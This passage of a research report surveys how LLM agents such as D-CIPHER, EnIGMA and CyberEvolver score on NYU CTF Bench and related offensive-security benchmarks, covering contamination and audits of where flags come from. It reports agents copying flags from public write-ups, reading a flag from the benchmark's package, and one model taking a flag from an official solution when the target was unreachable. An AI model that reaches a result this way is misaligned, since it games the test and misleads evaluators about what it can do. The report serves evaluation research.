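Zhuo and colleagues used the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, apparently the same one used with the baseline agent and D-CIPHER. With that model, the baseline agent solved 26 challenges, EnIGMA+ solved 32 and D-CIPHER solved 38. Each lead is therefore 6 challenges, whereas in the published comparison D-CIPHER led EnIGMA by 11 and EnIGMA led the baseline agent by 1. The new comparison is rough because the limits differ and eight challenges are missing, but it is fairer than the published one.

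### CTFTiny: 50 challenges and newer models

Running all 200 challenges for every model and setting is expensive, so Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, picked 50 of them to form CTFTiny. They aimed for challenges that were neither trivial nor prohibitively hard, judging difficulty by the results of 12 earlier configurations of D-CIPHER and CRAKEN, a related agent that adds a knowledge component. They rated 21 of the 50 challenges hard, meaning that at most three configurations had solved them, 12 moderate, 11 easy and 6 very easy.

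This selection makes CTFTiny much easier than the full benchmark. The ratings imply that the 12 earlier configurations solved between 28 and 51 percent of its challenges on average, while D-CIPHER's best score on all 200 was 22 percent. CTFTiny scores therefore aren't comparable with earlier scores on the full benchmark. The selection could also favour D-CIPHER over unrelated agents, because it was based on which challenges D-CIPHER and a related agent could solve.

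For comparing models within D-CIPHER, neither problem matters much. The researchers ran seven models, with one attempt at each challenge.

| Model in D-CIPHER | Solved, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 38 (76%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32 (64%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24 (48%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 (40%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 14 (28%) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 11 (22%) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 (8%) |

With 50 challenges, each one is worth 2 percentage points, and the standard error near the middle of the range is about 7 points. The gap between the top and bottom models is far too large to be chance, but the order of models with neighbouring ranks is less certain.

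Some of the newer models also overcame what had looked like a weakness of the agent. GPT-4o had failed collision_course in D-CIPHER, apparently because the executors lost track of the files. Claude 4 Sonnet, both Gemini models and Qwen3-235B solved it in D-CIPHER, although GPT-4.1 did not. However, Claude 4 Sonnet failed three of the five pwn challenges that the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet had solved without the auto-prompter. If the new runs included the auto-prompter, as D-CIPHER does by default, it may have lowered the stronger model's results too.

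Claude 4 Sonnet also solved shreeramquest, a web challenge that Zhuo and colleagues had excluded because they could not get it to run. Either their copy was faulty and the NYU team's was not, or the model found the flag without using the challenge's server.

Shao, Rani and colleagues used another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to read the logs of failed attempts and classify the causes. The most common cause was a lack of subject knowledge, followed by failure to turn a weakness into a working exploit. Poor delegation was among the rarest. This suggests that D-CIPHER's limits came more from the models than from how it organised them, though the classification relies on one model's judgement of the others.

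Even with the model and agent fixed, settings changed the score. Claude 4 Sonnet solved 38 challenges at the default settings, but only 32 to 34 at most of the lower values of top-p, a setting that limits the model to its more likely words. The researchers concluded that high temperature, high top-p and a medium limit on reply length work best for Claude. But all three conclusions seem to depend on the same default run, which had the highest score in each comparison. If luck added a few challenges to that run's score, all three settings would look better than they are.

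Doubling GPT-4.1's limit on reply length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens cut the number of challenges it solved from 20 to 10, a drop that is harder to attribute to chance.

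## 2026: newer models, public solutions and the evidence behind a flag

The best published score on all 200 challenges rose from 22 percent in early 2025 to 59 percent in April 2026. The later score comes from *Systematic Capability Benchmarking of Frontier Large Language Models for Offensive Cyber Tasks* (Merves, Conaway and colleagues, 2026). They ran ten models in an extended version of D-CIPHER, the agent that divides a challenge between a planner and executors. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus solved 118 challenges and Google's Gemini 3 Pro solved 104.

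The other eight models did much worse. According to Wizwand's *Capture The Flag on NYU CTF Bench full 200-challenge*, a list of published results, the third-best model solved 54 challenges and the last solved 5. All ten ran in the same agent, so the choice of model evidently matters a great deal. But Merves and colleagues caution that a score also depends on how well a model works with the agent's tools and its provider's interface. Software failures may therefore explain some of the very low scores.

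Merves and colleagues ran the agent in Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security testing, with more than 100 tools already installed. This raised the solve rate by 9.5 percentage points compared with Ubuntu, a general-purpose version. On the full benchmark, that would be 19 challenges, while D-CIPHER's lead over the baseline agent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 12. They also found that the auto-prompter often lowered the score in a well-equipped environment. Sonnet had also done better without it in 2025, and that result now seems less likely to be chance.

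Nobody seems to have published a score on all 200 challenges for the models that followed, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

### Old agents with newer models

In *CyberEvolver*, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the 2024 baseline agent with models from 2025 and 2026, which makes it easier to see how much the models have improved. The team used the 192 challenges that Zhuo and colleagues had been able to run, and cut off the agents' internet access so that none could look up a solution.

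| Model | Baseline agent, 4 attempts | D-CIPHER, 4 attempts | CyberEvolver, up to 16 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 35.4% | 42.2% | 54.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 22.9% | 27.6% | 32.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.2% | 26.6% | 35.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.7% | 20.8% | 29.2% |

In June 2024, GPT-4 solved 5 percent of the benchmark using the baseline agent with five attempts. Kimi-K2.5 solved seven times that share using the same agent with four attempts. The Fudan team's sandbox and 30-step limit differ from the 2024 set-up, but most of the increase probably comes from the model. Some of it could come from solutions the model saw in training, which it can still use without internet access.

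D-CIPHER beat the baseline agent with all four models, by 3 to 8 points. This supports the lead that its developers reported in 2025.

CyberEvolver, the Fudan team's own agent, starts from a very simple scaffold and rewrites it after each failure. A model reads the log of the failed run, diagnoses what went wrong, and produces several variants of the scaffold with different instructions, output handling or notes on hacking techniques. The agent runs these variants on the same challenge and develops the most promising ones further.

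The team also ran the original simple scaffold 16 times per challenge to separate the benefit of rewriting from that of extra attempts. With Kimi-K2.5, it solved 30.4 percent of challenges in one attempt, 38.6 percent in four and 39.6 percent in sixteen. Rewriting therefore added about 15 points to what repetition alone achieved. The scoring rule also matters, since allowing four attempts instead of one added 8 points, slightly more than switching from the baseline agent to D-CIPHER did.

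### Why 86 percent on CTFTiny is not 86 percent of the benchmark

The newest models have results on CTFTiny, the subset of 50 challenges from 2025. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, August 2026) audits six models running in D-CIPHER with a $3 limit per attempt. Three are from American companies (Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5) and three from Chinese ones (Qwen 3.7 Max, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2). Their median recovery rate on CTFTiny was 86 percent, or 43 of the 50 challenges. An attempt counted as a recovery if the correct flag appeared in it.

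Solving those 43 challenges guarantees a score of only 21.5 percent on the full 200. If a model also solved all the other 150, it would score 96.5 percent. CTFTiny's results can't narrow that range, because its creators chose challenges that earlier agents could often solve.

The two scores can be far apart. GPT-4.1 running in D-CIPHER solved 40 percent of CTFTiny in one attempt. In *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026), the same combination solved 14.4 percent of 180 challenges from the benchmark in three attempts.

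### The same agents in live competitions

Players have published solutions to many of the benchmark's challenges, so a model may have trained on the challenges or their solutions, a problem known as contamination. Lee and colleagues at KAIST built CTFusion to test agents on live competitions, before solutions came out.

Entering each agent as a separate team would have distorted the scoreboard, but if the agents had shared one account, once one solved a challenge, the others would have seen it marked as solved. CTFusion therefore puts a program between the agents and the competition that keeps a separate record of each agent's progress and forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge. If another agent finds the same flag later, CTFusion checks it locally.

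The researchers combined three models with EnIGMA and D-CIPHER and entered the combinations in five competitions in July and August 2025. Each combination had three attempts per challenge, limited to about $3 each. The researchers also ran the same combinations on NYU CTF Bench. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages, which are consistent with a total of 176 live challenges.

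| Model | EnIGMA, benchmark (180) | D-CIPHER, benchmark (180) | EnIGMA, live (176) | D-CIPHER, live (176) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35 (19.4%) | 26 (14.4%) | 17 (9.7%) | 9 (5.1%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 (17.2%) | 23 (12.8%) | 12 (6.8%) | 10 (5.7%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 (12.2%) | 19 (10.6%) | 9 (5.1%) | 9 (5.1%) |

The average solve rate was 14.4 percent on the benchmark and 6.3 percent in the live competitions. At SekaiCTF, 1,054 human teams solved at least one challenge, while five of the six combinations solved none.

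Contamination could explain this gap, but so could harder challenges. Lee and colleagues compared difficulty using the weights that the website CTFtime gives competitions, which are based partly on participation and partly on votes. The live competitions averaged 39.6 and the benchmark's averaged 31.6, so the live ones may have been somewhat harder. However, each weight describes a whole competition, not its individual challenges. The live competitions' weights also varied widely, with UIUCTF at 69, SekaiCTF at 55 and the other three at about 25.

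The models don't provide a clean comparison either, because all three have training data from after 2023, the benchmark's last year, and could have seen solutions to any of its challenges. Matching old and new challenges by the share of human teams that solved them would be a better test. Even then, the agents might do better on the benchmark because their developers had tuned them on other CSAW challenges. Lee and colleagues call their analysis suggestive rather than conclusive.

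On the benchmark, EnIGMA beat D-CIPHER with every model, reversing the 2025 ranking. But D-CIPHER did unusually badly. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved 19 of 200 challenges in three attempts for CTFusion, half the 38 it had solved in one attempt in its developers' test. EnIGMA's result with Sonnet was much closer to its 2024 score.

One possible reason is that about 39 percent of D-CIPHER's failed attempts hung, according to the logs, compared with 21 percent of EnIGMA's. An attempt can hang when, for instance, a program never returns control to the agent. EnIGMA's separate debugger and server sessions may help prevent hangs. But the researchers also modified both agents to work with CTFusion, and those changes may have suited D-CIPHER less well.

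### Looking up the answer

Contamination happens during training, but an agent with internet access can also find a solution during the test. To see how often this happens, Lee and colleagues added web search to D-CIPHER. Its solve rate on the benchmark rose from 12.59 to 24.07 percent, or 62 more solves across the three models.

They then searched the logs and found 71 cases in which the agent had relied on a published solution. In 63 of them it copied the flag, and in the other 8 it followed a write-up. Once, the agent installed the benchmark's software package and read the flag from it. The 71 cases could account for the entire gain, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because some cases may be repeated attempts at one challenge, and D-CIPHER might have solved some of the challenges without searching.

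The researchers also told the agent to begin with a web search, and the example plan in its instructions mentioned researching both techniques and solutions. They defend the use of search by arguing that human players look things up too. In one run, the agent read general tutorials on memory errors and then worked out an attack on target_practice, a pwn challenge, as a human player might. During a live competition, a search is likely to find only this kind of help.

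The benchmark's public files contain the flags, which makes such lookups easy. CSAW's *Agentic Automated CTF 2025*, a contest for AI agents on 50 of the challenges, distributed the flags in the same way and relied on a rule against hard-coded answers, which is a weaker safeguard than the Fudan team's internet block.

### An instruction not to use prior knowledge

Lee and colleagues also tried to measure how much D-CIPHER relied on remembered solutions. They changed only its prompt, adding an instruction that began "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment".

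| Model in D-CIPHER | Usual prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 26 of 180 | 17 of 180 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 of 180 | 18 of 180 |
| Both | 49 of 360 (13.6%) | 35 of 360 (9.7%) |

The researchers conclude that a significant part of D-CIPHER's success probably comes from recalling or reconstructing known solutions. The evidence for this is weak because chance could explain much of the 3.9-point difference, which has a standard error of about 2.4 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent samples.

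An instruction also can't remove what a model has memorised. A model can't reliably distinguish ideas from a write-up of this challenge from ideas in a textbook, so it may keep using remembered solutions, and the test could then underestimate contamination. Taken literally, the instruction rules out the ordinary security knowledge that every challenge requires. A model that follows it might drop a standard technique or stop sooner, which could make the test overestimate contamination.

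Giving the same instruction on live challenges would help separate these effects. The models have no solutions to remember there, so any drop would come from the instruction itself or from chance.

### Tracing a flag to its origin

Milner and colleagues examined how agents had obtained correct flags. Their audit covers 1,435 attempts on 240 challenges from CTFTiny, Cybench, HackTheBox and InterCode-CTF.

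The audit method, CTF-Abacus, first merges the actions of D-CIPHER's planner and executors into one timeline. It then finds where the correct flag first appeared and whether it came from the challenge, an outside source or the model's own reasoning. Finally, a language model looks for the first action that really attacked the target. If the agent attacked the target and then saw the flag there, the solve counts as genuine. If the flag came from the target without an earlier attack, the audit classes it as exposed. When a flag first appears in the model's reasoning, human experts decide whether the model worked it out, remembered it or guessed it.

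The 1,056 recovered flags break down as follows. The counts were calculated from the published shares and the experts' decisions.

| Origin of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Seen after an executed attack | 770 | 72.9% |
| Worked out in the model's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Exposed by the challenge | 151 | 14.3% |
| Remembered or looked up | 17 | 1.6% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear | 3 | 0.3% |

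The last three rows make up the 16.2 percent of flags without adequate support. Most of these were exposed flags, which an agent could read without carrying out the intended attack. For example, all six models recovered the directly exposed flag in Robust_cbc without an attack.

One of the 17 remembered or looked-up flags came from DeepSeek V4 Pro, which couldn't download the program it was supposed to examine but called the challenge "well-known" and produced the correct flag. Another came from Claude Opus 4.8, which couldn't reach a Cybench website, so it took the flag from the organisers' public solution.

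CTFTiny had the lowest unsupported share of the four benchmarks, at 8.6 percent, and Cybench had the highest, at 31.0 percent. Counting only flags that followed an executed attack lowers the average score on CTFTiny by about 11 points, which would reduce the median from 86 percent to roughly 75 percent. That is still high, so exposed flags explain only a small part of the newest models' success on these challenges.

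However, the low number of remembered flags doesn't rule out contamination. The audit detects a remembered flag only if the model outputs the flag before encountering it in the challenge. A model that remembers the method from a write-up and then carries out the attack gets credit for a genuine solve. Milner and colleagues can therefore show that an agent carried out an attack, but not that it worked out the method itself.

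The classification is also uncertain in places, because the judging model has no reference solution and must infer which action was the attack. On an easy challenge, for example, reading the text inside a program may be either the intended solution or a way around it. Security researchers who checked 92 runs without seeing the verdicts agreed with 93.5 percent of the genuine-solve verdicts and 86.7 percent of the exposed-flag verdicts. Claude Opus 4.8 was both one of the six models tested and one of the two judges, but the other judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, produced similar results.

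### How many challenges work?

Some NYU CTF Bench challenges don't run properly, and researchers disagree about which ones. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo and colleagues used 192 of the 200 challenges, while Lee and colleagues used 180 for CTFusion.

The Fudan team names the eight challenges missing from the set of 192. Seven failed to start and one lacked a required file. Lee and colleagues rebuilt three of these eight and failed to repair a fourth, scp_terminal. The other four aren't in their list of faulty challenges. Lee and colleagues also gave up on ten challenges that are still in the set of 192. Whether a challenge counts as broken therefore depends partly on who tries to run it and how hard they try to repair it.

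The total of 180 is hard to reconstruct. Lee and colleagues start from 210 challenges, although the benchmark has 200. They set aside 4 that they had used during development and describe 26 as needing changes, which leaves 180. But they also report rebuilding at least 10 of the 26 and keeping another 5 unchanged, so more than 180 should have been available.

The same number of solves can therefore produce different scores. In CTFusion's tests, GPT-4.1 in EnIGMA solved 35 of 180 challenges, or 19.4 percent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in EnIGMA+, the revised version of EnIGMA, solved 35 of 192, or 18.2 percent. On the full benchmark of 200 challenges, 35 solves would be 17.5 percent.

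These differences grow as scores rise. GPT-4's 10 solves from June 2024 are 5.0 percent of 200 challenges and 5.2 percent of 192. Claude 4.5 Opus's 118 solves are 59.0 percent of 200, but would be 61.5 percent of 192 if none were among the eight excluded challenges.
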